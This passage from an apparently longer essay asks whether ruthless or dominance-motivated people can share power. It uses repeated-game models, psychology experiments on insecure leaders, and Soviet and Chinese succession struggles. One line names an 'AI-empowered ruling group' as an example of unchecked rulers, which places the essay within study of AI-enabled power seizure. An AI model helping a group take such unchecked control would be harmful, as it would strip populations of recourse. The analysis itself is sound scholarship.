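| *k* = 1 (only the gap matters) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

A man who cares about rank needs more patience to keep an agreement. Cooperation is worth less to him because his colleague also prospers, and he fears mutual cheating less because his colleague will suffer too. At *k* = 1, he cares only about his lead over his colleague, so he finds mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally good. The threat of retaliation then has no effect, so no amount of patience will make him keep the agreement. If both men are like this, they will never both prefer one bargain to another, because any gain in one man's lead is a loss in the other's.

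The pact lasts only if each man's discount factor is above his own threshold, so its survival depends on the more rank-concerned of the two. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.7. The pact would be safe between two selfish men, but not between a selfish man and a moderately rank-concerned one. If the selfish man knew how much his partner cared about rank, he might reasonably cheat first.

It also matters whom a man wants to be ahead of. A co-ruler who compares himself with foreign presidents may have a *k* of 0 towards his own colleagues, and may even be glad when they prosper because it makes the country stronger. A co-ruler who compares himself with his colleagues, for example by counting their portraits in the ministries, is much more dangerous. A general measure of competitiveness doesn't distinguish between the two.

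People who want to be on top cooperate a little less in the games, which is some evidence that rank concern matters. Social value orientation, the strongest predictor in the 2020 meta-analysis, is very close to *k* with the sign reversed, and its correlation with cooperation was 0.26. But researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide imaginary money, which is almost a game itself, so part of that correlation comes from measuring the same behaviour twice. Questionnaires about the wish to outdo others avoid this problem, and their correlations with cooperation were weaker, at −0.12 for competitiveness, −0.11 for envy and −0.09 for the desire for power. Most of these studies used a single round, where defecting is the better choice even for someone with no rank concern, so they can't test the prediction that rank concern reduces cooperation most in long relationships that selfish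 people would keep up.

### Patience, trust and pleasure in harm

A dark trait could also weaken a pact by making someone less patient. The discount factor combines how much a person cares about later rewards with how likely he thinks it is that the relationship will last. A man might value next year's rewards at 90 per cent of this year's, but think there is an even chance that illness or a revolt will end the arrangement before then. His discount factor is 0.45, so he will cheat even though he is not impulsive. An impulsive man could have the same discount factor in a perfectly secure regime. Impulsive, hostile psychopathy should therefore be worse for a pact than the cold, fearless kind.

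The games give little support to this idea. In the meta-analysis, impulsivity correlated at only −0.05 with cooperation, and self-control at 0.03, which could be chance. But laboratory players usually get their money within hours or weeks. An experimenter may also fix the chance of another round, so that personal patience matters little. These results are a poor guide to whether an impatient man could keep an agreement for ten years.

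Distrust can break a pact between people who would both prefer to keep it. Suppose a player thinks the other man will follow grim trigger with probability *p* and will otherwise always defect. If he cooperates with a cheat, he loses 1 point in the first round before he finds out. He does better by cooperating only if *p* is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). With a discount factor of 0.6, he must think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that his colleague is sincere. At 0.75 the figure is 20 per cent, and at 0.9 it is about 6 per cent. A cynic who thinks only one colleague in ten is sincere will refuse to cooperate unless his discount factor is about 0.85 or more.

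The laboratory evidence on trust is fairly consistent. In the meta-analysis, the general tendency to trust people correlated at 0.14 with cooperation, across 144 samples and more than 35,000 people. Trust was also the trait that came closest to matching Popov and Thielmann's predictions. Machiavellianism, which includes a cynical view of others, had a small extra effect beyond D in some of the games that involve trust. A group of cynics may therefore fail to share power even if none of them planned to betray the others. Information about colleagues can also reduce trust. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners.

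Someone who cooperates first risks being let down by his partner, and in the meta-analysis people who were comfortable with risk cooperated slightly more (a correlation of 0.10). The willingness to take risks that might lead a co-ruler to attempt a coup might also lead him to meet a colleague without his guards.

Finally, some people enjoy hurting others. Suppose a man gets *e* extra points of pleasure each time he defects against his colleague. The first betrayal is worth 5 + *e* and every later round of mutual cheating is worth 1 + *e*, so the threshold becomes (2 + *e*)/4. If his pleasure is worth 1 point, his discount factor must be at least 0.75. If it is worth 2, he likes mutual cheating as much as cooperation, and nothing will deter him. Rank concern has a similar effect, but a sadist may be easier to live with, because he can torment prisoners and leave his colleagues alone, while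 a man who needs to outrank his colleagues can't satisfy that wish on anybody else.

There is little evidence about sadism. The correlation of −0.18 comes from only eight samples. The six that used social dilemmas gave −0.04, so the overall figure must depend mostly on the few results from other games.

### What happens over many rounds

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested how traits affect cooperation when people play the same partner repeatedly. Their experiments involved 792 people, mostly students, who earned about £20 each. The researchers first measured their intelligence and personality, then on a second day put people with similar scores in the same session without telling them why. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 48 points each, mutual defection paid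 25 each, and a lone defector got 50 while the other player got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, and when a game ended the players got new partners.

The more and less intelligent groups began by cooperating about equally. By the end, the more intelligent group was cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the other group about 40 per cent. Much of the gap arose because less intelligent players more often defected immediately after a round in which both had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but put the relationship at risk. The researchers think that these players knew which rule to follow but failed to apply it. Each lapse made the partner less willing to cooperate, so the gap grew. The more intelligent players punished defectors at least as readily as the others did.

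Personality had weaker effects. Groups high in agreeableness cooperated more from the first round, but their advantage faded with experience. Proto and colleagues did not measure the dark traits, but agreeableness is the closest trait they tested to the opposite of ruthlessness, so the fading is evidence against the view that ruthless people can't sustain cooperation. Groups high in conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly, dutiful and careful, cooperated less than others. The researchers trace this to cautiousness, one part of the trait, because a player who cooperates risks getting only 12 points.

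They also ran the experiment with only a 50 per cent chance of another round. Cooperation was then low in both intelligence groups, apart from one unusual session. The threat of retaliation was strong enough to sustain cooperation in both versions, since the grim trigger calculation requires a discount factor of only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. But a player also has to trust his partner. With these payoffs, he needs to believe there is at least a 16 per cent chance that his partner is sincere if the chance of another round is 75 per cent, and at least a 38 per cent chance if it is 50 per cent. The expected length of the relationship seems to matter a great deal, since even intelligent groups cooperated far less in the shorter game than other intelligent groups did in the longer one.

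The meta-analysis is less conclusive about repetition. Thielmann and colleagues found that most traits predicted behaviour about equally well in single and repeated games, though few studies of the dark traits used repeated games (six samples for psychopathy and seven for narcissism). When they also adjusted for how strongly the players' interests conflicted, psychopaths cooperated even less in repeated games than in single ones. Only HEXACO agreeableness, which is mostly about forgiving people who have treated one badly, clearly mattered more with repetition. Forgiveness would matter because long relationships are bound to include misunderstandings. Under grim trigger, a troop movement that one man mistakes for a plot ends the pact for ever, whereas a forgiving colleague might ask for an explanation first. The vindictiveness that goes with high D scores could therefore do more harm over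 ten years than in a single round, but no experiment has run for long enough to show this.

Members of a ruling coalition are probably cleverer than average and know that they will deal with each other for years, and both should help even unpleasant people cooperate. But the intelligence experiment shows that small differences in behaviour can grow into large differences between groups, so a correlation that is weak in a single round may become stronger over repeated rounds.

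### What a game for twenty pounds leaves out

The largest stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with control of a country. Nobody knows whether ruthless people would become more careful with more to lose, or whether people who are honest when 5 euros is at stake would stay honest when a presidency is. If they didn't, the gap between ruthless people and others would narrow, but possibly because everyone behaved worse.

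The players also came from the general population, where very few people are extremely ruthless, so a correlation of −0.16 mostly describes the difference between slightly nicer and slightly nastier people. It may underestimate the difference for extremely ruthless people, if they behave in a way that nobody in the middle of the scale does. The players were also mostly anonymous strangers who could not talk, choose their partners or ask friends about them, whereas co-rulers can do all three.

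The most serious omission is that a player who is cheated in the laboratory can always take revenge in the next round, while a co-ruler who has been arrested or shot cannot. We can add this to the earlier game by supposing that a betrayal has a probability *s* of removing the other man. If it succeeds, the traitor gets 5 in every later round, and if it fails, he faces mutual defection as before. This divides his old threshold by 1 − *s*. For a selfish man, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if a betrayal has a one in four chance of success, and to 1 if the chance is one in two. Beyond that point patience can't sustain the agreement, because a patient man also values the many years of ruling alone.

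Even a perfectly patient man will break the pact if his chance of success is high enough, and how high depends on his character. A man with moderate rank concern (*k* = 0.5) will attack if his chance is above 22 per cent, a selfish man if it is above 50 per cent, and a man with some goodwill (*k* = −0.5) only if it is above 86 per cent. All three would break the pact if a surprise attack were nearly certain to work, and none would if it were nearly certain to fail and they all expected to be in power for a long time. Their characters would make a difference only between those extremes.

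## What happens when several dominant people share control?

The players in those games were playing for money and had no rank to lose. Members of a small ruling coalition do have rank to lose, so they also notice who speaks first, who runs the intelligence service and who looks likely to end up on top. Psychologists have studied the fear of losing rank mostly by putting one person in charge of a group. They have studied powerful equals in separate experiments, with participants who did not necessarily enjoy dominating others. Few researchers have put several domineering people in one group to see how they treat each other.

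### Leaders who could lose their place

The psychologists Jon Maner, Nicole Mead and Charleen Case ran fourteen experiments to test when leaders harm their own groups. Maner and Mead reported the first five in *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), and Maner and Case described all fourteen in *Dominance and Prestige*.

Participants first rated how well statements described them. "I like to give orders and get things going" measured dominance motivation, and "I like to be admired for my achievements" measured prestige motivation. The experimenters then gave each person one of three positions. An insecure leader could direct the others, judge their work and decide their pay, but might lose the role depending on how everyone performed. A secure leader had the same powers and was certain to keep them. In an equal group, everyone had the same authority and pay. The experimenters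 also mentioned, as if in passing, that one member of the group was especially good at the task.

Insecure leaders with strong dominance motivation sidelined their group's expert, even though using that person's skills would have helped the group succeed. In a puzzle-building task, they made the expert the timekeeper and let less able people direct and build. When they had to send one person away, they sent the expert and kept someone the experimenters had described as inept. When they held clues that the group needed, they kept most of the best ones to themselves.

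Insecure leaders with strong dominance motivation kept a close watch on skilled subordinates. In an experiment from *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012), participants arranged a seat for themselves and one for a skilled subordinate. These leaders left about 5 inches between the seats, while similar people in groups of equals left about 25. Those who worried most about being outperformed sat closest.

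Case and Maner found that the same kind of leader tried to stop the expert from making friends. These leaders limited the messages the expert could exchange with others, put him in a room alone, chose a way of working that left no time for personal conversation, or paired him with someone whose personality was likely to clash with his. They did none of this to less skilled members. In another experiment, these leaders gave a hard mathematics task to a student of English literature and creative writing, although a verbal task was available.

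Leaders with strong prestige motivation, by contrast, gave the expert an influential job, shared the clues and encouraged friendships, even when they might lose their position as a result. But Maner told Stone, in *Why bad bosses sabotage their teams*, that he had preliminary evidence of prestige-motivated leaders also harming their groups when their subordinates' admiration was at stake. The two motives were correlated at 0.30 to 0.65 across these experiments. If the correlation is 0.5, people two standard deviations above average in dominance motivation will average one standard deviation above it in prestige motivation. Many members of a ruling group would therefore want both to be feared and to be admired, and these wishes would conflict.

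### What each condition would mean for co-rulers

Maner and Mead stress that most leaders served their groups. Leaders harmed their groups only when they had strong dominance motivation, could lose their rank and faced no rival group. When the experimenters told participants that their group was competing against another, even the most dominance-motivated leaders gave the expert an influential role and came to see skilled members as allies. Each of these laboratory conditions has a rough counterpart in politics.

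| Condition in the laboratory | What dominance-motivated people did | Closest political case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure leader | Served the group | A dictator whom nobody can remove |
| Insecure leader, no rival group | Withheld information, sidelined and isolated the expert | A chairman whose colleagues could replace him |
| Insecure leader, rival group | Served the group | The same chairman during a war |
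| Equal members, fixed roles | Served the group | Co-rulers whose equal shares nobody can change |

No member of a small ruling coalition has secure rank. If the members also have no serious enemy, their leader is in the position that brought out the worst behaviour. An AI-empowered ruling group that feared neither its own population nor any other country would be a clear example.

Co-rulers without a leader don't fit any row of the table. Nobody in the equal groups could rise above the others, but a co-ruler can. Since the possibility of losing rank set off the bad behaviour, such co-rulers probably resemble insecure leaders more than members of the equal groups. But they would also have less opportunity to misbehave. The leaders in these experiments could assign jobs and decide pay, and their subordinates had no way to hit back, whereas a co-ruler who tried to make an equal the timekeeper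 would meet resistance.

These tactics would be dangerous in a coalition. A leader who withheld information and kept his ablest colleague from making friends would be dismantling the court that holds a leader to his promises in Myerson's model, perhaps without breaking any explicit promise. His colleagues might also see this as preparation for a purge and move against him first.

In two experiments by Maner and other colleagues, people high in either dominance or prestige motivation became more cautious when they held a high rank that they might lose, while secure leaders took more risks whatever their motives. In one experiment, participants could bet any part of $5 on their performance in a task and triple their bet if they did well. In the other, they played the balloon game that Salvato and colleagues used with Mafia prisoners. These results suggest that an insecure, dominance-motivated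 co-ruler might quietly weaken his colleagues for years without attempting a coup, at least until he feared that they were about to remove him.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experimenters decided at random who would be an insecure leader, so we can reasonably conclude that insecurity caused the change in behaviour. But they did not assign dominance motivation at random. People who like giving orders may differ from others in many other ways, any of which could explain their behaviour.

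Wilson's *Why Groups Fail* describes the participants in Case and Maner's experiments as students earning credit for an introductory psychology course, who were led to believe that they were in charge of three other students. The expert they sidelined was therefore only a description on a sheet or a screen. It is easier to be petty to someone you have never met, and losing the leadership of a puzzle task has almost no consequences. As with the games for small sums of money, higher stakes could either widen or close the gap between dominant people and others.

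The consistency of the results is also slightly suspicious. One small circle of researchers ran all fourteen experiments, and every experiment broadly supported their predictions. Even if the effect is real and each experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that all fourteen would succeed is only about 4 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, each experiment would need about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Either the effects are very large, or some failed experiments or unfavourable analyses went unpublished. The effect of insecure rank on dominance-motivated people is probably real but smaller than reported.

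Each group also had only one real leader, so the experiments show what a domineering person does to someone he sees as a threat, but not how a second domineering person responds.

### Powerful people among equals

*Failure at the top* (Hildreth and Anderson, 2016) reports that groups of powerful people did worse than other groups, both when the researchers assigned power at random and when the participants were real executives. The study chose people by position rather than temperament.

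The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes one of the student experiments, in which one student led another for five minutes while they built a tower from toothpicks and sweets. The researchers then formed groups of three people who had held the same position and asked each group to invent a new organisation. The groups of former leaders were less creative, argued more, shared less information and had more trouble concentrating. Leaders had been chosen at random, so the difference can't come from the kind of person who becomes a leader. It apparently came from the five minutes they spent in charge of another student.

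In the experiment with executives, researchers grouped 158 managers from a large health-care company by power, with the top four together, then the next four, and so on. Each group had to agree on which of four candidates to hire as chief financial officer. According to Entis, in *Study: Powerful People Don't Work Well Together*, the highest-ranking groups agreed less than half the time and the lowest-ranking groups 86 per cent of the time. Video recordings showed that the more powerful executives spent more time competing for position.

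That difference is large, but it comes from a small number of groups. If 158 managers formed groups of four at three levels of power, there were about 13 groups at each level, and the gap amounts to five or six of them. Senior executives also differ from junior ones in age, experience and probably personality, so this experiment alone can't show whether the difference came from their position or their personal traits. Hildreth and Anderson got a similar result when they gave students power at random and had them negotiate, which makes position the more likely explanation.

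Lack of ability can't explain the failures, because power tends to help people when they work alone. In Quartz's *Powerful people are terrible at making decisions together*, Hildreth says that a boss gets used to instant obedience and feels uncertain in a room full of peers. Members of a ruling coalition would face the same change whenever they left their own ministries to meet as a council.

Co-rulers who fail to agree on a finance chief haven't betrayed one another. They could disagree about most things and still leave one another alone, as long as their original bargain covered what mattered. They would be in more danger when something new came up that the bargain did not cover, such as who should command a new kind of weapon, because they would then have to agree quickly.

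Greer and Zhao divided people into teams of two and told half of the teams that they were powerful marketing managers and the other half that they were less powerful consultants. Vozza (2017) reports that they concluded that paranoia, not ego, causes the trouble between high-ranking people. If they are right, giving each member of a ruling pair reliable information about the other's plans would help more than choosing humbler members. Hildreth and Anderson blame status fights, lack of focus and poor sharing of information. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who suspects his partner will tell him less.

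### Does power make people worse?

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) used real money to test whether power corrupts. In their first study, they chose 162 leaders at random from 478 Swiss business students. Each leader decided once how to divide points between himself and his followers, who had no say. He could keep the default division, give up a little to make it more equal, or take an antisocial option. With one follower, the antisocial option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the follower. Some leaders could also take a very antisocial option, which gave them 150 points and took 180 from their followers in total.

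The researchers measured power by the number of followers (one or three) and the number of options (three or four), and estimated the chance that a leader would take an antisocial option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second study, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the antisocial option. They told everyone the result and had 168 of the students act as leaders for fifteen rounds. Of these leaders, 72 chosen at random gained extra followers after five rounds and an extra option after ten. Among leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand, 47 per cent of those without extra power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 per cent of those who gained power.

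The students had also taken a personality test that measured honesty as the HEXACO model defines it. Honest leaders took fewer antisocial options at the start, but extra power corrupted them as much as it did less honest leaders.

Not all of this is evidence that power changes people. A leader with four options faces a bigger temptation, and he may give in to it without having become a worse person. Adding followers also made the harm look smaller. The researchers kept the total loss in proportion to the leader's gain, so three followers lost 20 points each where a single follower would have lost 60. Many people who would not take 60 points from one person might take 20 from each of three. By the same reasoning, a ruler would probably find it easier to take a little from millions of subjects than a lot from one colleague, whose loss he would see in person and who could retaliate.

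Still, there is some evidence that power can change personality. Mead et al. (2018) found that gaining power increased the exploitative and entitled part of narcissism in people with high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues found that the corrupting effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. If this is right, testing future rulers before they take office would miss some of the differences that later matter.

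### Trait and office compared

Bendahan and colleagues' first study allows a rough comparison between the effect of a position and the effect of a trait. The rise from 39 to 78 per cent is a shift of about one standard deviation on a bell curve. Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.26 with generosity in the Dictator Games that Thielmann and colleagues pooled, so two people would have to be about four standard deviations apart on that trait to differ as much as leaders in the weakest and strongest positions did. The games are not identical, and part of the effect of position comes from a bigger temptation, but position clearly mattered more than personality in these experiments.

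This weakens the claim that dominant people in particular are unfit to share power, though it doesn't make co-rulers more likely to get on well. The claim compares dominant people with ordinary people in the same position. If holding office causes most of the bad behavior, a council of ten people picked at random would also squabble over rank and take more than their share.

The effect of temperament can also depend on position. In experiments by Maner and his colleagues, people high and low in dominance motivation behaved differently in an insecure position but alike in secure or equal ones. A study that averaged over all positions would find a weak correlation between the trait and bad behaviour, even if the trait mattered a good deal in the insecure position that co-rulers are likely to occupy. The weak correlations from one-off games between strangers may therefore understate how much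 dominance motivation matters in a ruling group, although the evidence for this comes mostly from the same fourteen experiments.

### When the others can hit back

A domineering colleague is less of a problem if the others can combine against him. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,246 participants in total, that tested whether people do this. In the first, 352 students at a Dutch university formed 58 groups, each playing the executive committee of an advertising firm. The managing partner wanted a merger, which needed a majority vote. The other members had their own aims, such as promotion or a better project, and could make private deals with him or with each other before a secret ballot.

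Of the five role-players whose support was uncertain, 2.4 on average voted against the managing partner. For each extra point he scored on dominance motivation, on a scale from 1 to 7, the number of opposing votes rose by about a third of a vote. The researchers measured his motives before the exercise, so his score was not simply a result of the voters' decision to oppose him.

In the second study, 400 online workers read a message from a group leader named Anton. One version threatened to remove people from the project for sloppy work, and the other offered advice and asked them to help each other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the desire to replace him averaged 4.25 among people who got the threats and 2.00 among those who got the other message. Removing Anton required all three workers to oppose him, and if they failed, he would see who had opposed him before he set their bonuses. People who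 got the threats were also more eager to message the other workers about him.

Ronay and colleagues cite an analysis by the anthropologist Boehm and others of 48 small-scale societies, in which groups acted together to remove an overly dominant leader in 80 per cent of cases. A coalition whose members reliably did this would keep its domineering members in line. But a dominance-motivated leader would try to stop his colleagues from talking to one another, and whichever side acted faster would win. Colleagues who remove one man for bullying also learn how to remove a member, and may then do the same to someone they suspect of much less.

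The Dutch role-play contains one of the few direct tests of how a committee of dominance-motivated people behaves. Ronay and colleagues found that groups in which the members, and not just the leader, had stronger dominance motivation were no more likely to vote against him. They voted against him slightly less, though this could be chance. The test is weak because the group averages were similar and the members were trying to win promotions in a fictional firm. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that several dominance-motivated people will automatically turn on their leader.

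### Teams that stay together

Groups that last for an hour can't show whether people learn to trust each other. Grijalva, Maynes and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the "I" in team*, followed NBA basketball teams through the 2013–14 season. They estimated the narcissism of about 400 players from nearly 35,000 tweets and the players' Twitter profile pictures (Manne, 2019, *Narcissists make bad teammates*). They then looked at how well the teams coordinated and performed in every game of the regular season.

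Teams with higher average narcissism coordinated less well and so performed worse. The same was true of teams with one very narcissistic player, or with narcissists in central positions such as point guard, the player who usually directs the attack. As players got to know each other, coordination improved on less narcissistic teams but stayed about the same on narcissistic ones, so the gap had grown by the end of the season. The researchers had expected the narcissistic teams to get worse.

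This suggests that dealing with each other for years may do less to teach some groups of co-rulers to cooperate. It also supports the idea that one difficult member can damage a group that is fine on average. But the harm was missed passes, not broken agreements. A basketball player can't imprison a teammate, his coach can bench him, and a court will enforce his contract.

The researchers' measure of narcissism also has a weakness. They counted photos of players flexing their muscles, going shirtless or posing with trophies as signs of narcissism (*Why do star players sometimes hurt their team's performance?*, The Conversation), but some modest players may have posed this way on marketing advice.

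These teams always had an opponent, which was enough to make selfish leaders cooperate in Maner and Mead's experiments. But another NBA study found that higher stakes against an opponent can have the opposite effect. Uhlmann and Barnes compared baskets with assists, the passes that lead directly to a basket, for all 30 teams over nine seasons. Players passed less in the playoffs, when winning mattered most. A likely reason, according to *Basketball Teams Play More Selfishly During Playoffs* in Discover, is that each basket a player makes in the playoffs raises his salary the next year.

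An outside enemy may therefore unite a group only when no member can gain personally from the fight. Co-rulers at war need someone to command the army, and a general who wins gains fame and loyal troops. His colleagues might cooperate with him until victory is near and then start to worry about him. The leaders in Maner and Mead's experiments had no prospect of this kind of personal gain.

Co-rulers might try to avoid fights over rank by openly choosing a chief. They may end up with a ranking anyway, since Bendersky (2012) notes that working groups without a formal hierarchy inevitably develop an informal one. Many theorists think a clear hierarchy helps a group coordinate, but Hays and Li (2022) argue that unequal power harms teams whose members also differ widely in how much respect they get, because people in such teams hide what they know from one another. A coalition's chief could also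 still lose his place, and that was the condition in which dominance-motivated leaders withheld the clues and sent the expert away.

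## Did past ruling groups break up because of who was in them?

Dictators lose power to their own colleagues more often than to anyone else. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied how the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost office. About two-thirds lost it by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of that group, or nearly half of all the dictators.

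Dictators also purge members of their own ruling groups. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) studied coups that replaced a country's whole leadership. It identified 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, that governed between 1948 and 2000. It counted a member as purged if the dictator expelled him and he also lost every other powerful post. Dictators purged 31 of the 289, or 10.7 per cent, and the figure is 12.5 per cent if five members who resigned under pressure are included. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) had found a rate of 15.9 per cent in 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020.

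These percentages are low partly because the members served for short periods. The 289 people served about 1,000 years between them, so dictators purged roughly 3 per cent of members a year. At that rate, a group of five has about a 15 per cent chance of at least one purge in a given year, and about an 80 per cent chance over ten years. Purges tend to come in clusters, so the true chances are somewhat lower.

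However, the count leaves out members who got rid of the dictator. In Afghanistan, for example, Hafizullah Amin had President Taraki assassinated, and this is not counted as a purge. Groups that shared power successfully can also be almost absent from the data, because Goldring and Matthews follow each body only until its first leader leaves. Brazil's generals ruled for 21 years, but the data include only two of them, over two weeks in April 1964.

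### Two explanations for the same betrayals

These rates are weak evidence that people in ruling groups are unusually treacherous, because a high rate of betrayal is likely whether the cause is their character or their situation. Ordinary people might also betray each other where no court enforces promises and the loser of a quarrel may die.

The same problem affects the most striking pattern in Goldring and Matthews' data, which concerns the people who planned the original coup. Goldring and Matthews distinguished these key plotters from other members, and civilians from members who came from the armed forces or security services.

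| | Members | Purged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, key plotter | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Armed, not a key plotter | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Goldring and Matthews argue that a dictator usually keeps armed colleagues because they help him resist uprisings and foreign enemies. But a man who helped to overthrow one ruler, they argue, has shown that he is willing to do it, and he also has the best claim to a share of power. After adjusting for how long members had served and other factors, they estimate that an armed plotter had a 6.4 per cent chance of being purged in a given year, compared with 0.5 per cent for other armed members.

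Character could explain the pattern just as well. If plotters accept more risk than other officers do, some of those 14 men may really have been planning another coup. Goldring and Matthews' explanation is about incentives, but it also relies on a difference between people, because the dictator in their account takes his colleague's part in the coup as a sign of what sort of man he is.

It is more useful to study groups whose members stayed much the same while their situation changed, or groups of different people in similar situations.

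### Stalin's circle

Sheila Fitzpatrick's *On Stalin's Team* (2015) is a history of the dozen or so men who worked with Stalin from the late 1920s until he died in 1953. They included Vyacheslav Molotov, his deputy; Kliment Voroshilov, who ran the military; Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the political police; and Nikita Khrushchev. A reviewer for Times Higher Education called them a "remarkably stable core". They ran important sectors such as the railways and heavy industry, and did not compete with Stalin for the leadership.

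These men were responsible for many deaths. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes a 1957 meeting at which Marshal Georgy Zhukov accused Molotov and another member, Lazar Kaganovich, of approving the execution of 38,679 people during the Great Terror of the 1930s. Zhukov read out a condemned general's plea for his life, on which Kaganovich had written that the man deserved only death. If willingness to kill made people unable to work together, this group should have collapsed quickly.

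Stalin's team shows that ruthless men can cooperate for decades under a leader they fear, but Stalin's rule was a poor test of whether its members could share power. None of them could remove him, so they were not a small ruling coalition while he lived. He could destroy any of them. Jan Rudzutak, an early member, was shot in 1938, and Stalin had Molotov's wife arrested a decade later. Stalin also kept watch on his own team, according to The New York Review of Books. A reviewer for The Independent wonders how much power Stalin shared, since he personally drove the collectivization of farms and the great purges.

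Stalin's lieutenants became a small ruling coalition on 5 March 1953, as he lay dying. Torigian describes how they undid the arrangements Stalin had made five months earlier, when he attacked Molotov in a speech and promoted younger men. The Presidium, the party's top body, now had ten members. Georgy Malenkov became premier, with Beria, Molotov, Kaganovich and Nikolai Bulganin as his deputies. According to Australian Book Review, the whole team thought the system needed reform and wanted less terror, partly because Stalin had seemed to be preparing a new purge of the leadership.

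The ten members of the Soviet Presidium who agreed to share power after Stalin's death kept that agreement for less than four months. In June 1953 army officers arrested one of them, Lavrentiy Beria, at a Presidium meeting, and the others later had him shot.

Beria had not seemed to be trying to provoke his colleagues. He released Molotov's wife the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother, banned torture and telephoned Khrushchev if a day passed without a call. Torigian, drawing on newly opened documents, finds that Beria rarely had real disagreements with the others about policy. His views on East Germany were close to Molotov's, although many accounts say that he fell because he wanted a softer line there.

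Beria's colleagues feared him because he commanded the political police, which had its own troops and an archive of what each of them had done under Stalin. Malenkov and Khrushchev avoided talking at Malenkov's home because they thought Beria was listening, though they later learned that it wasn't bugged. Khrushchev warned Malenkov that special divisions were on their way to Moscow. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later admitted as much, but said, "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk."

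This fits the situational explanation well. Someone with Beria's powers would have frightened any group, and his colleagues could not safely dismiss him by a vote, since he could have arrested them as soon as they raised it. But his reputation mattered too, because they had watched him work for Stalin and found it easy to believe the worst of him. His archive was also dangerous to them only because they had taken part in the killings themselves.

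The members disagreed about what to do with Beria. Molotov wanted "more extreme measures" than dismissal. Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, wanted to put Beria in charge of the oil industry, where he might still be useful. Kaganovich claimed that he had suggested weakening Beria without removing him, and even Malenkov's draft speech for the meeting proposed only a demotion. An army marshal refused to make the arrest, so the plotters found others. These accounts come mostly from the participants, who had reasons to make themselves look either decisive or merciful. If they are roughly right, the milder men did not change the outcome, because a few determined colleagues with soldiers in the next room were enough to remove Beria.

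Four years later, the same people settled a similar quarrel without killing anyone. Khrushchev was by then the leading figure, and Torigian writes that he antagonized his colleagues and ignored collective leadership. In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium, including Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich, tried to remove him. Zhukov, now defence minister, refused to accept their decision and used military planes to bring members of the much larger Central Committee to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. The losers got minor jobs far from power. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and lived until 1986.

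The personalities of Khrushchev, Molotov and Kaganovich can't have changed much in the four years after Beria's arrest, but their circumstances did. The leaders cut the political police, appointed an army officer as one of its deputy ministers and turned its security branch into a committee under closer party control. None of the losers of 1957 commanded armed men, so Khrushchev could leave them alive at little risk. He saw more danger in Zhukov, who did, and dismissed him four months after Zhukov had saved his position.

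Stalin's circle is some of the best evidence for the situational view because it shows the same people in different circumstances. But the group also lost Beria, the police chief, who may have been the one member the others couldn't live with. The events of 1953 and 1957 don't let us separate the effect of disarming the police from the effect of losing him.

### How the struggles were decided

Torigian compares these two struggles with two in China after Mao died in 1976. Without warning, palace guards arrested the Gang of Four, a group of radical leaders that included Mao's widow. By 1981, Deng Xiaoping, a hero of the civil war, had pushed aside Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng.

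Torigian finds that the evidence from all four struggles fits a model in which personal prestige and damaging information matter more than policy, contenders fight over which body gets to decide, and the army or police can choose whose orders to obey. He tests this against a model that many political scientists assume, in which contenders win by offering supporters the best rewards or policies, a defined group of people does the choosing, and soldiers and police simply carry out the result.

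He traces this to weak institutions. He calls an institution strong if its rules are clear and someone outside the quarrel enforces them. Party rules entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee, but nobody was in a position to insist on it. Rules still had some influence. The winners took care to make their victories look legal, and the losers accepted defeat rather than split the party.

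Many of the motives Torigian describes are personal but are not matters of temperament, which might seem to leave little room for personality as an explanation. Zhukov, for example, gladly took part in Beria's arrest because he believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested, and a mild-tempered man might have held the same grudge.

However, one of Torigian's findings supports the personality view. Most of the elite in both the Soviet Union and China expected collective leadership after Stalin and Mao died, but Malenkov and Hua, who seemed readier to share power, lost to Khrushchev and Deng, who refused to. A struggle without firm rules may favour people who dislike having equals. But these are only two contests, and Torigian credits much of Deng's success to his standing with the army, so a more modest war hero might also have won and then behaved differently in office.

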